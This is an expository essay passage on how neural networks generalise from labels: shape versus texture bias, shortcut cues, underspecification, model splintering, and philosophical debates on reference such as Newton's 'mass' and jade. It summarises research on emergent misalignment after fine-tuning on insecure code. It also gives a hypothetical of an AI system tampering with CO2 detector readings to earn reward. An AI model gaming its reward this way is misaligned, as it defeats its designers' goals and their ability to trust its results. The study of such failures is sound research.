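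Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about what the textures in the original test showed. They also objected that a network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent, though the second is far better at using both. They built a new set of 6,000 pictures with clearer cues and measured how highly a network ranked the right label for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49, or almost no preference, on the new one.

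The claim that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape is therefore too simple, at least for ResNet-50. So a single beach photograph would not show which kind the cow classifier tracks, because the network might use the grass when there is a lot of it and the outline of the cow when there isn't.

### Newer models

Many models newer than the networks in the 2018 study lean towards shape. *Vision-language models* take in text as well as pictures, so a person can ask them what a picture shows. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave such models the original pictures, in which shape and texture conflict. When the models had to choose a category from a list, they chose the shape about 62 per cent of the time on average, well above ResNet-50's 22 per cent but far below the human figure. Rewording the question could push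 the share as low as 49 or as high as 72 per cent.

Kim and colleagues also found a preference for shape in two families of large vision models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Their new test showed this preference clearly, but the old test did not detect it in most of the OpenCLIP models.

A model can prefer shape without seeing shapes as people do. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested models on pictures of scenes whose parts together form a hidden figure. People see the figure easily, but GPT-4o named it in 15 per cent of the pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21 per cent, even when told to look for a shape.

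Three studies from 2026 suggest that whether a network prefers shape or texture depends heavily on how it learns. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* found that standard vision networks mostly followed texture when it conflicted with shape, but moved towards shape when language guided their training. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* reports that generative models lean towards shape much more than traditional convolutional networks do. In *The Shape of Events*, a network's preference for shape moved close to the human range after it learned from event data, which emphasise edges. The paper describes this only as a shift in preference, because its results do not show that the network had stopped relying on texture.

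### Cues that predict the label equally well

In ImageNet, texture may simply be the better guide to the label, and a network that relies on it may only be following the evidence. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ruled this out by making several cues predict the label perfectly. They used small pictures of simple figures that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. In a version with only colour and shape, every figure with label 1 might be a red square, every figure with label 2 a green ellipse and every figure with label 3 a blue triangle. A network could get every training label right by using either cue.

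The test pictures covered all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes, including those absent from training, such as red triangles. A network that follows only colour gets all nine right when scored by colour, but only the three from training, or 33.3 per cent, when scored by shape. The researchers could therefore tell from the scores which cue the network used.

The researchers trained three very different kinds of network, each from ten random starting points, and every network relied most on colour. Two of the three architectures scored near 100 per cent when tested on colour and close to 33.3 per cent on every other cue. The third, a ResNet, also made some use of size, shape and orientation. When the researchers removed colour from the set of competing cues, the networks relied most on size.

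They repeated the experiment with photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three cues fully explained how the networks got the training combinations right, so the networks were probably also tracking a kind that nobody had labelled and that people have no word for.

The networks could have learned the neglected cues. When Scimeca and colleagues trained them on all the combinations, with labels that followed shape, the networks learned shape. The researchers attribute the preference for colour to there being far more weight settings that produce a rule based on colour than one based on shape, which makes a search that begins at random more likely to end at colour. They connect this with Kolmogorov complexity, since earlier work had found that many more weight settings produce simple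 functions than complex ones. Colour is the simpler cue because one coloured pixel is enough to identify it, whereas shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels.

Goodman showed that the simplicity of a rule depends on the language we describe it in. For a network, the architecture and the form of the input in effect determine that language. Which cue the network prefers is therefore a definite fact that researchers can measure, but this gives no reason to think that the simpler cue is the one people meant.

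### Predictive features and available features

A network may even rely on a cue that predicts the label less well than another. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

They built artificial data in which they could change each property separately. Every example has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, *z_s* for the shortcut and *z_c* for the core feature. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the label. The network never receives the two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

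*x* = α_s *z_s* **w**_s + α_c *z_c* **w**_c,

where **w**_s and **w**_c are random directions. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without making it any more informative, much as a wide lawn fills more of a photograph than a distant cow.

Because the two features are correlated, even the statistically best classifier would make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how far a network's reliance on the shortcut exceeded that classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1. When both features matched the label 90 per cent of the time, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive. In one case the excess was 0.53. Deeper networks had a stronger bias.

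The researchers also proved a result about very wide networks with two layers. If the units are linear, availability makes no difference. If they are *ReLU* units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature whenever

*a_s* μ_s > *a_c* μ_c.

Here *a* is a feature's availability and μ is its average distance from zero, in standard deviations, for examples with the same label. Higher predictivity corresponds to higher μ, with predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 giving μ values of about 1.28 and 1.04. A shortcut that is right 85 per cent of the time should therefore beat a core feature that is right 90 per cent of the time once it is about a quarter more available. A shortcut that is right only 60 per cent of the time would have to be about five times as available. The proof relies on several approximations,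 so these figures illustrate the trade-off rather than predict how a real classifier would behave.

Real networks behave in broadly the same way. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds that often match the species. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify the birds and varied how often the background agreed with the label. The more often the two agreed, the less accurate the networks were on pictures where they conflicted, and accuracy fell much more steeply than it would have for the best possible classifier. The networks did better on these pictures when the birds were made larger or when patches of the background or its colour were removed.

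The two properties are harder to separate outside artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability from trained models and found that it rose as the shortcut correlated more closely with the label. A developer who finds that a network uses grass may not be able to tell how much of this comes from the photographs and how much from the way networks learn.

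### How architecture continues a pattern

An architecture can also determine what a network does in places where it has no examples at all. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of straight pieces. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, write each piece as

*f*(*x*) = *W_i* *x* + *b_i* for every *x* in region Ω_i,

where *W_i* and *b_i* are constants for that region. Training can put many short pieces where there are many examples, so that together they look like a smooth curve. But the outermost pieces have nothing beyond them and run on in a straight line for ever.

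Suppose a network learns to square numbers from examples between −1 and 4, and the last straight piece of its graph passes through the correct answers for 3 and 4, which are 9 and 16. That piece has a slope of 7, so for an input of 10 the network gives 16 + 7 × 6 = 58 instead of 100. More examples from the same range will not help much, because the true curve has a slope of 8 at 4, and a straight line with that slope reaches only 64 at 10.

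Rocha and colleagues cite a theorem by Xu and others that trained ReLU networks approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. Such networks can therefore continue a rule correctly if the rule is linear and the examples are varied enough. Changing the type of unit changes how the network continues the rule, but the shape of a single unit doesn't always predict the change. A network of GELU units, a smoother type, diverged on both sides when Rocha and colleagues measured it, although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

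The rule "square the number up to 4, then follow a straight line" is the natural way for a network made of straight pieces to continue past 4, though it looks to us like one of Goodman's gerrymandered rules.

In a classifier, the straight lines are the scores for the labels. If the score for "cow" rises faster than the score for "not cow" in some direction, the gap between them keeps growing. A gap of 2 gives "cow" a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995. This is why ReLU networks can be extremely confident about inputs far from their training data, a result Rocha and colleagues report from earlier work. The result applies less to cows on beaches, because pixels have a maximum brightness, so no photograph can go very far in any direction.

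Architecture matters for ordinary pictures in other ways. The network that sorted stars and moons by position was *fully connected*: every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. It could treat each place in the picture differently. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional design would have prevented this shortcut. They list architecture as one of four sources of bias, along with the training data, the loss function and the method of adjusting the weights. The usual loss, for example, does little to make a network keep learning once it has found one simple cue that works.

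### The random seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) investigated how much arbitrary choices such as the random seed matter. They call a training procedure **underspecified** if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

The researchers trained groups of models that differed only in choices such as the seed, then gave them *stress tests*, which check for behaviour that ordinary tests miss. A stress test may compare a model's accuracy on different groups of people or use data from a new source. It may also change one thing about an input, such as replacing the grass behind a cow with sand, to see whether the answer changes. Models with equal scores on ordinary tests differed on the stress tests in every area they examined, including computer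 vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Some models that differed only in their seed had learned different shortcuts.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which relying on a shortcut improves the score on the training distribution. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks contained real information about the diagnosis, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse, and we should expect every seed to lead to much the same fault. But a network trained on Ann's photographs scores equally well whether it tracks cows or grass, so the seed can affect which it learns.

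In contrast to these findings, the networks trained by Scimeca and colleagues relied on colour from all ten starting points, probably because colour is so much easier to learn than shape that a new seed hardly ever changes the result. Chance has more influence when two cues are about equally easy to learn. Ann could find out whether this is true of "cow" and "thing on grass" by training 20 networks and showing each of them a cow on a beach.

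### What earlier training contributes

A network's bias can also come from what it learned earlier. Lu and colleagues tested this by imitating how human eyesight develops. They trained one ResNet-50 on 1.5 million sharp photographs. They trained others on the same collection, but started with blurred, low-contrast, weakly coloured versions and gradually improved the quality, following how a person's eyesight improves between birth and age 25.

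On the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, the ordinary network chose the shape 34 per cent of the time. The network given the strongest version of the developmental training chose it 90 per cent of the time, which is within the human range, but its ordinary accuracy was lower. A milder version raised the share to 70 per cent and improved accuracy from 63 to 65 per cent.

These networks were trained on somewhat different pixels from the ordinary one, so the poor pictures themselves, rather than their order, might have caused the difference. To check, the researchers trained another network on the same range of picture quality in random order. It chose shapes less often than the one trained in the human sequence. The order of the training pictures therefore affected which cue the network came to use, although the labels were the same throughout.

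This question is sharper for language models because developers nearly always *fine-tune* them, meaning they further train a model that has already learned a great deal. If the new examples all come from one narrow area, they don't settle how widely the model should apply what it learns from them. Suppose every example shows an assistant writing code with security flaws. "Write insecure code" fits all the examples, and so does "behave badly whatever the task". The first rule is nested inside the second, as "cow" is inside "mammal", and there are no examples from outside programming to separate them.

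Models often learn something closer to the broad rule, a result researchers call **emergent misalignment**. After fine-tuning on insecure code, for instance, a model may give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with programming. A small change to the model can be enough to produce the effect. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied it in a model with 14 billion weights by adding very small sets of new weights to nine of its layers.

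Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a training run that would teach a model a narrow task without changing the rest of its behaviour. The conference version of their paper, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describes 29 learning-rate schedules, all tested with one model and one narrow subject. No run produced a model that behaved better on broad questions while matching or improving on the usual training loss. Changing the schedule was not enough to find a good narrow solution, though this does not prove that the model has none.

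Zhang and colleagues' other results help to explain why. They compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The changes were similar for questions like those in the training set and for unrelated questions, so the effect of fine-tuning was not confined to the subject it covered. They could also predict how well the fine-tuned model would behave on particular questions from the activity those questions produced *before* fine-tuning. Apparently, the model's earlier training had already grouped some situations together, and the effects of fine-tuning spread within those groups.

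Such a prediction is weaker evidence than an experiment. To show that earlier training makes the difference, researchers would need to fine-tune models with different training histories on the same examples and compare the results, as Lu and colleagues did with early vision.

The broad effect is also less stable than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the damage almost at once, largely because their responses differed in length from the bad ones, which made length itself a shortcut. When the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again move back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that longer test questions substantially changed how much misbehaviour the standard test detected.

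A single score can also obscure what a model has learned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. "Behave badly whatever the task" is therefore only a rough name for the rule a model has learned, just as "texture" was for ResNet-50.

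### Dispositions and mistakes

A network's dispositions, meaning the answers it would give if shown different pictures, determine which kind it tracks. The claim that this kind is also the extension of the network's concept goes further. If it were true, inductive bias would fix reference, and a thorough set of stress tests would reveal what any learned concept stands for.

But this brings back the disjunction problem, because a network that calls every dog on a lawn a "cow" would then be right every time. Kripke made a similar objection to explaining meaning by dispositions when he discussed quaddition. People who mean addition are sometimes disposed to give the wrong sum, so their dispositions don't always match what they ought to answer.

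Whether a network's occasional lapses count as mistakes depends on which concept we attribute to it. Suppose it answers "cow" to nearly everything on grass but fails to detect grass at dusk. We could describe the same dispositions by saying that it has a concept of things on grass and makes mistakes in poor light, or that it has a concept of things on grass in daylight and makes no mistakes.

Defenders of the dispositional view would have to know a concept's extension before they could count only answers given under good conditions, because the best conditions for applying a concept depend on which concept it is. They could exclude answers given at dusk as made under poor viewing conditions, but good viewing conditions also vary with the concept. A close photograph in which a cow fills the frame is ideal for deciding whether something is a cow, but useless for deciding whether it is on grass.

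The experiments raise a further problem for the view that dispositions fix a concept's extension. Gavrikov and colleagues changed how much models relied on shape or texture by rewording a question, without changing the weights or the pictures. On this view, a model's concept of a cat might therefore cover different things under different wordings. Likewise, if Ann trained 20 networks from different seeds and they gave different answers for the beach pictures, she would have 20 concepts, each correct by its own standard.

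If the concept's extension is not the kind the network tracks, the network can be wrong when it calls the dog on the lawn a "cow". Its bias explains why it gave that answer, but something else must determine what the concept refers to and so make the answer false. Geirhos and colleagues say that a network with a shortcut does generalise, but not "in the intended direction", meaning the direction intended by the people who trained it.

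## Model splintering and rival kinds that come apart

When the cow classifier is shown a cow on a beach, people know the right answer. They see a cow and no grass, because their concepts of both apply to beaches as easily as to meadows. But when a human concept covers several things that have always occurred together, people too may be unsure how to apply it once those things occur separately.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described this problem in 2020, arguing that we define our concepts inside some model of the world and that every such model is incomplete. Honour, for example, has at various times covered a person's integrity, reputation, rank and chastity. People could treat honour as a single clear thing where these went together, but anyone who wants to reward it today has to choose among them.

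In a later post, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman distinguished two parts of the problem:

- **Model splintering** occurs when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the move to another.
- **Value splintering** occurs when model splintering makes a goal, a preference or a reward function invalid.

Suppose designers want an AI system to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and they reward it for low readings from detectors around the world. As long as nobody tampers with the detectors, low readings coincide with low levels of the gas. If the system learns to alter the readings, it can earn the reward without doing what the designers wanted.

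Armstrong and Gorman add that we could equally say the concepts stayed the same and only the correlation between them broke. They think both descriptions are possible because most of our labels stand for collections of correlated features, not anything fundamental.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong's main worked example uses two imaginary kinds of object invented by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium.

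Armstrong describes a model as *M* = {*F*, *E*, *Q*}, where *F* is the set of features, *E* is the set of situations the model covers, and *Q* gives the probabilities that connect the features. A new model *M*\* is a *refinement* of *M* if it covers everything *M* covers and does at least as well by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A function *q* turns a new description of an old situation into the old description, usually by leaving out detail. For example, it turns both "a litre of nitrogen" and "a litre of oxygen" into "a litre of gas".

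Suppose a supervisor who pays attention only to colour trains a machine to count rubes. The supervisor's reward function *R* gives one point for each red object. The machine also detects shape, texture and glow, so it needs a reward function *R*\* that uses its own features and agrees with the old one wherever the old one applied:

*R*\*(*e*\*) = *R*(*q*(*e*\*)).

Many functions meet this condition. The machine could count red objects or count cubes. It could also use an odd formula that gives 1 point for being a cube, ½ for being smooth and ½ for not glowing, and subtracts 1 for being red. A rube then scores 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1, and a blegg scores 0.

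The extra features do no harm as long as every object is an ordinary rube or blegg, because all three rules give the same total. The reward function splinters when a smooth blue cube that doesn't glow arrives, because the rules score it differently. It scores 0 if the machine counts red objects, 1 if it counts cubes and 2 on the odd formula.

*Technical model refinement formalism* defines a refinement as splintering a reward function if there is no unique *natural* way to extend the function to the new model. A feature splinters if a reward for having that feature would splinter. The word "natural" is necessary because "count every red object except this one" also agrees with the old rewards. If such grue-like rules counted, one more ordinary rube would be enough to splinter the concept. Armstrong suggests that a natural rule is a simple one, but leaves open how to measure simplicity, so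 the definition still faces Goodman's problem.

The metals inside the objects cause a different problem. In training, all the rubes contained palladium and all the bleggs contained vanadium, but neither the supervisor nor the machine knew this. Later the machine learns to detect the metals, and many red cubes outside the training data turn out to contain vanadium. The table gives invented figures for a new batch of 100 objects.

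| | Palladium inside | Vanadium inside |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 60 | 15 |
| Blue egg | 5 | 20 |

The batch contains 75 rubes if we sort by appearance and 65 if we sort by metal, and the two methods disagree about 20 objects. We can't tell from the supervisor's old labels which method is correct, but we might be able to tell from the purpose of the sorting. A factory that extracts palladium has a good reason to sort by metal, but a shop that sells red ornaments doesn't.

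### New situations and new descriptions

In an ordinary shift in the data, the situations change but the terms for describing them stay the same. For example, the training set had no photographs of a cow on a beach, but Ann could have described one in advance and written a guideline for it.

Splintering can also involve a change in the terms. In the supervisor's model, a red cube with palladium and a red cube with vanadium have the same description, "red", so the supervisor could not have written a guideline for telling them apart, or even asked which of them counts as a rube.

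The difference is less sharp for a neural network. An image classifier always receives a grid of pixels, so in one sense its features never change. But the features it computes from the pixels may change, or the concepts of the people who use it may. Armstrong applies the same formalism to both kinds of case, because a concept can splinter when a wider range of situations separates features that used to coincide.

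Armstrong also points out that a machine's model can splinter without the machine detecting it. Suppose that in training every red object is a cube and every cube is red, and that the machine registers only colour.

1. The machine moves to a wider world in which colour and shape vary independently. It still registers only colour, so the one natural way to continue is to count red objects.
2. It then learns to detect shape. It has been counting red objects of every shape, so the natural way to continue is still to count red objects.

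Neither step involves a choice between rules. But if we compare the final model directly with the training situation, counting cubes fits the training just as well as counting red objects. A machine that had learned about shape first would have had to choose between the two rules. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the original training situation, not just with the model before it.

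### Newton's "mass"

The same thing can happen to the concepts of physics. Philosophers have discussed Isaac Newton's word "mass" at length since Hartry Field wrote about it in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity contains two quantities that Newton's word might stand for. A body's *rest mass*, *m*, is the same for every observer. Its *relativistic mass* depends on its speed *v* relative to the observer:

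relativistic mass = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light.

| Speed | Relativistic mass compared with rest mass |
|---|---|
| 30 km/s (the Earth in its orbit) | greater by about 5 parts in a billion |
| One tenth of the speed of light | greater by 0.5 per cent |
| Nine tenths of the speed of light | 2.3 times as great |

To an observer at rest relative to the Sun, the Earth's relativistic mass exceeds its rest mass by about 30 trillion tonnes. This is a tiny fraction of the Earth's mass, and nobody in Newton's time could have detected it. The two masses agreed, as far as anyone could measure, for every body that Newton and his followers studied.

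Field considered two Newtonian beliefs about mass. Newtonians believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, which in relativity is true of relativistic mass but not of rest mass. They also believed that a body has the same mass for all observers, which is true of rest mass but not of relativistic mass. Both beliefs were central to Newtonian mechanics, so neither quantity fits it clearly better.

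Causal contact doesn't settle which of the two quantities Newton's word "mass" referred to, because anyone who weighed a stone was in contact with both. If the word referred to nothing, then Newton said nothing true about the masses of the planets, which is hard to believe.

Field concluded that the word "mass" **partially denoted** both quantities. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that there is sometimes no determinate fact about whether a term refers to one thing or another. Newtonians could still say true and false things about mass. A sentence is true if it is true whichever of the partially denoted things the word is taken to refer to, false if it is false in every case, and otherwise neither.

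| Sentence | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth. | true | true | true |
| Momentum is mass times velocity. | false | true | neither |
| Mass is the same for all observers. | true | false | neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, *and* mass is the same for all observers. | false | false | false |

The last result is odd, because the whole sentence is false although neither half is. It fits the history quite well, though, because relativity showed that Newtonians could not keep both principles but did not show which one was mistaken.

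Someone who thinks Newton meant rest mass by "mass" can try to rescue both principles by redefining velocity. Physicists often divide the distance a body travels by the time that passes on a clock carried with the body, instead of the time on the observer's clock. Momentum is then rest mass times this new velocity. But then it is unclear whether Newton's word "velocity" meant the new quantity or the ordinary one. The two agree almost perfectly at everyday speeds, so the indeterminacy has only moved from "mass" to "velocity".

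### The islanders and the aeroplane

In "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), the philosopher Mark Wilson imagines islanders who have a word for birds but have never seen an aeroplane. One day a large aeroplane comes down on their island. If they first see it in the air, they call it a great silver bird, and from then on they use the word for aeroplanes as well. If they first find it on the ground in the jungle, with its crew living inside, they call it a house and deny that it is a bird.

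In both versions the islanders believe they are using their word as they always have. Everything before the aeroplane arrived is also the same, including the birds they had seen, what they had said about them and how they had taught the word to children. Wilson takes this to show that their earlier use did not determine whether the word covered aeroplanes, and that this depended instead on where they happened to see one first.

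The story resembles Armstrong's two orders of learning. Before the aeroplane, the kinds "bird" and "flying thing of some size" may have had the same members on the island. The order of the islanders' later experiences determines which kind they then use the word for.

A causal theorist could object that one group of islanders is wrong. If their ancestors introduced the word to name a kind of animal, an aeroplane was never a bird, however the islanders first came across it. But the ancestors may never have distinguished kinds of animals from things that fly, because they had no reason to.

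Real words have developed in a similar way. English speakers say that a container ship sails from Rotterdam, although it has no sails. When all large ships used the wind, "travel by ship" and "travel by ship using the wind" described the same voyages. When steamships appeared, speakers could have kept "sail" for wind-driven voyages, and it would be strange to say that either usage gets the old meaning wrong.

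Wilson later concluded that many scientific words work like this even when their use is settled. De Benedetto (2022), in *Frameworks, Models, and Case Studies*, explains Wilson's proposal that a word such as "force" or "hardness" has a patchwork of local uses. Each *patch* has its own vocabulary, range of application and rules of reasoning, plus principles for carrying information to neighbouring patches. If Wilson is right, splintering is less of a breakdown than Armstrong's term suggests, because a concept may never have been unified, and engineers could still use it successfully by staying within the right patch.

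### Jade

Jade is a real case in which people used one word for two natural kinds. Putnam pointed out in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* that the word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The two can look and feel very much alike, but jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, whereas nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron.

Putnam's theory can allow for this. If the samples people had in mind included two minerals with different structures, the word may cover both. Putnam said the same would have been true of "water" if H₂O and XYZ had both been common on Earth.

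In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), the philosopher Joseph LaPorte argued that the history of jade is less favourable to Putnam. Chinese craftsmen had worked nephrite for thousands of years before large quantities of jadeite began to arrive from Burma in the eighteenth century. LaPorte holds that they could tell the new stone was different but accepted it as jade anyway. A European chemist established in 1863 that the two were separate minerals, but speakers went on calling both jade.

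If this is right, something close to Twin Earth has happened. People with a word for one substance met another that resembled it, found out that the two differed in composition, and kept using the word for both. LaPorte concludes that the word's earlier use did not settle whether it applied to jadeite, and that people made its meaning more precise when they applied it to the new stone.

A defender of Putnam could say that the word "jade" originally covered only nephrite and that its extension later changed. On Devitt's version of the causal theory, speakers ground a word again whenever they apply it to a sample in front of them, so repeated applications to jadeite could eventually change the word's reference. The first people to call jadeite "jade" would then have been mistaken, but later speakers would have been right once the reference had changed. This account is coherent, but it is hard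 to find evidence that favours it over LaPorte's.

### The case for discovery

The main disagreement is whether a concept that splinters already had a definite extension that people later discovered, or whether people later decided what its extension would be.

The best argument for discovery starts from ordinary scientific error. Putnam imagined that Archimedes might have mistaken a piece of metal for gold because he had no test to tell them apart. Modern chemists could show him that the metal behaves differently from the rest of his gold. Putnam thought Archimedes would then agree that it had never been gold, rather than reply that it was gold by the standards of his time. This makes sense only if the extension of his word already depended on more than the tests he had. If chemists had settled the extension by decision centuries later, Archimedes would have made no mistake, and they would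 have learned nothing about the substance he was talking about.

*Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2010) gives another reason why a word can keep its reference while theories change. Norton compares identifying a word's referent to working out the number of coins in a bag from their weight. If each coin weighs about 5 grams and together they weigh 51 grams, there are ten coins. The small error does no harm because there can't be 10.2 coins. Norton calls a range of possible referents *sparse* if they are well separated, and *dense* if there is always another one close by. When the range is sparse, people can hold quite a few false beliefs about a thing and still refer to it, because nothing else fits their beliefs better.

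Norton applies this to mass, disagreeing with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that Newton and Einstein used the word for different things because Newtonian mass is conserved and Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy. Norton replies that both theories assign the Moon the same mass, to within barely measurable errors, and use it in nearly identical laws at low speeds. He concludes that both refer to the same physical property of the Moon.

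This reply works well against Kuhn but less well against Field, whose two candidates both come from relativity. Norton loosely describes mass as the property that measures a body's resistance to acceleration. At high speeds, the force needed for a given acceleration depends on whether the force acts along the direction of motion or across it. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the resistance is 12 times the rest mass along the direction of motion and 2.3 times across it. At low speeds every candidate fits Norton's description, so we can't use it to choose between them.

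Norton also uses sparseness to explain why readers who know some chemistry find Twin Earth baffling. There are only so many elements, and no compound of them other than H₂O could share all of water's ordinary properties. But jadeite and nephrite show that different substances are sometimes very similar, so we have to check case by case whether a word is in a sparse region. Norton thinks people's answers about Twin Earth depend on whether they are realists about science, and he does not expect the dispute to end while they disagree about that.

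### The case for decision

Friedrich Waismann, who had worked closely with Ludwig Wittgenstein, gave the best-known argument on the other side in 1945. He held that most empirical concepts have **open texture**. However carefully we define such a concept, we cannot foresee every situation in which we might have to apply it. As De Benedetto recounts, Waismann's examples include a cat that grows gigantic, a friend who keeps disappearing, and a substance that resembles gold but gives off a new sort of radiation.

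Open texture, which Waismann called "something like the possibility of vagueness", differs from vagueness itself. "Bald" is vague because we constantly meet people who are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. "Gold" has hardly any borderline cases in practice, but Waismann thought it was open-textured because some could turn up.

De Benedetto reports a more exact definition from Stewart Shapiro and Craige Roberts (2019). A predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the predicate's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the predicate applies. Everyone accepts that established use can fail to settle this. Putnam replies that the facts, such as the hidden structure of the samples, then settle it, and Waismann's followers answer that sometimes the facts don't settle it either.

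All natural gold consists of atoms with 79 protons and 118 neutrons, so "atom with 79 protons" and "atom with 79 protons and 118 neutrons" applied to the same atoms in every sample anyone had dug up. In the twentieth century, physicists made atoms with 79 protons and 119 neutrons. These are radioactive, and half of them turn into mercury in less than three days. Chemists call them gold because they define an element by its number of protons.

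A supporter of discovery can say that this was the right answer all along, since the number of protons explains nearly all of gold's chemical behaviour. A supporter of decision can reply that people had also valued gold because it lasts, and nothing in their use of the word ranked chemical behaviour above durability. The chemists had an excellent reason for their choice, but that doesn't show that earlier speakers had already made it.

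Wilson's story suggests a more general test. Suppose a word could have developed in two ways, and the speakers in both histories were competent, well informed and thought they were following earlier use. If the two groups would have ended up with different extensions, and nothing earlier shows that either group was mistaken, it is hard to see what could have made one extension correct from the start. Iron pyrites fails this test because well-informed speakers would refuse to call it gold in any plausible history. The aeroplane passes, and jade probably does too if LaPorte's history is accurate.

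So the two sides may each be right about different words. Discovery is the better account when one candidate explains the samples much better than its neighbours do, and decision is better when several explain them equally well. On this compromise, Newton's "mass" is a case of decision. Most physicists today use "mass" for rest mass alone, but that doesn't show that Newton did.

Open texture also limits what labellers can pass on. If the word "cow" does not settle a case, a better record of what Ann intended would not help, because there is nothing further to record.

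### The drifting cancer detector

A learning system can change its own categories while people are still using it. Cappelen and Dever imagine a program that developers train in the usual way to detect cancer early. They then let it go on looking for patterns in new cases and adjusting its categories. After some time, it disagrees with many of the labels in its original training set. Cappelen and Dever describe three things that might have happened:

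- *It has become better.* The original labels contained mistakes, and the program now detects cancer more accurately than the people who trained it.
- *It has become deeper.* "Cancer" turns out to be a confused category that lumps different conditions together and separates similar ones. The program now tracks a category that makes more medical sense.
- *It has gone off the rails.* The program now tracks a random collection of features of blood chemistry that are of no medical interest.

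The amount of disagreement does not show whether the program or the original labels are wrong. Suppose the program now disagrees with the original label in 80 out of 1,000 old cases. Doctors would have to look for evidence outside the training set, such as how the 80 patients' illnesses developed and which treatments helped them. If most of the patients the program newly classed as having cancer later developed tumours, the labels were probably wrong. If the patients in its new category had nothing in common except some blood measurements, the program is probably wrong.

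From this evidence, the doctors could learn what the program tracks, but not whether its output still stands for cancer. If the program has improved, they have little reason to doubt that the output still does. If the program has gone wrong, they could say either that its output still stands for cancer and is now usually wrong, or that it has come to stand for the blood measurements and is usually right. Cappelen and Dever think that an externalist has to ask whether the changes preserved the program's reference, and that Kripke's account offers no simple way to answer this.

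They note that a human researcher whose use of the word "cancer" drifted in the same ways would raise similar questions. But the researcher probably intends to keep talking about the same disease, which is Kripke's condition for keeping a borrowed reference. The program has no such intention, unless we count that of its developers.

A program that has become deeper is the hardest to interpret, and it most closely resembles Newton's "mass". Field's rule is one way to describe the period of change. If the output partially denotes both cancer and the new category, a "yes" is true for a patient who belongs to both, false for a patient who belongs to neither, and neither true nor false for a patient who belongs to only one. That would be an honest description, but the patient who belongs to only one would still need to know whether to have treatment.

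Another of Cappelen and Dever's examples shows that even a program's error rate can depend on what its output stands for. A bank trains a program to predict which borrowers will default, then retrains it to reduce the money lost. Suppose that it misjudged 50 out of 1,000 loans before retraining, costing the bank £2 million, and now misjudges 70, costing £1 million. If its output still stands for default, it has become less accurate. But Cappelen and Dever point out that the output may now stand for *costly* default, in which case some of the 70 are not mistakes.

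They find it plausible that many such questions have no predetermined answer, and that the correct answer will depend on decisions speakers make as they get used to these systems. They suggest that in 100 years people may have stable ways of interpreting such cases. They therefore lean towards decision, at least for machines. That view seems right for the program that has become deeper, since two reasonable hospitals could adopt different conventions for its output. It is less convincing for the program that has gone astray, because no convention would make a random set of blood measurements a reason to operate.

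## Concept extrapolation by keeping several candidates and asking

Ordinary training produces one network that applies one rule to new pictures. If several rules fit the labels, the network ends up with one of them and nobody sees the others. Some researchers instead look for several rules that fit the examples, find new cases on which the rules disagree, and ask a person about a few of those cases. Asking can help whether or not the old concept already covered the new case, because the person can either report what they meant all along or decide now.

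### Noticing an ambiguity

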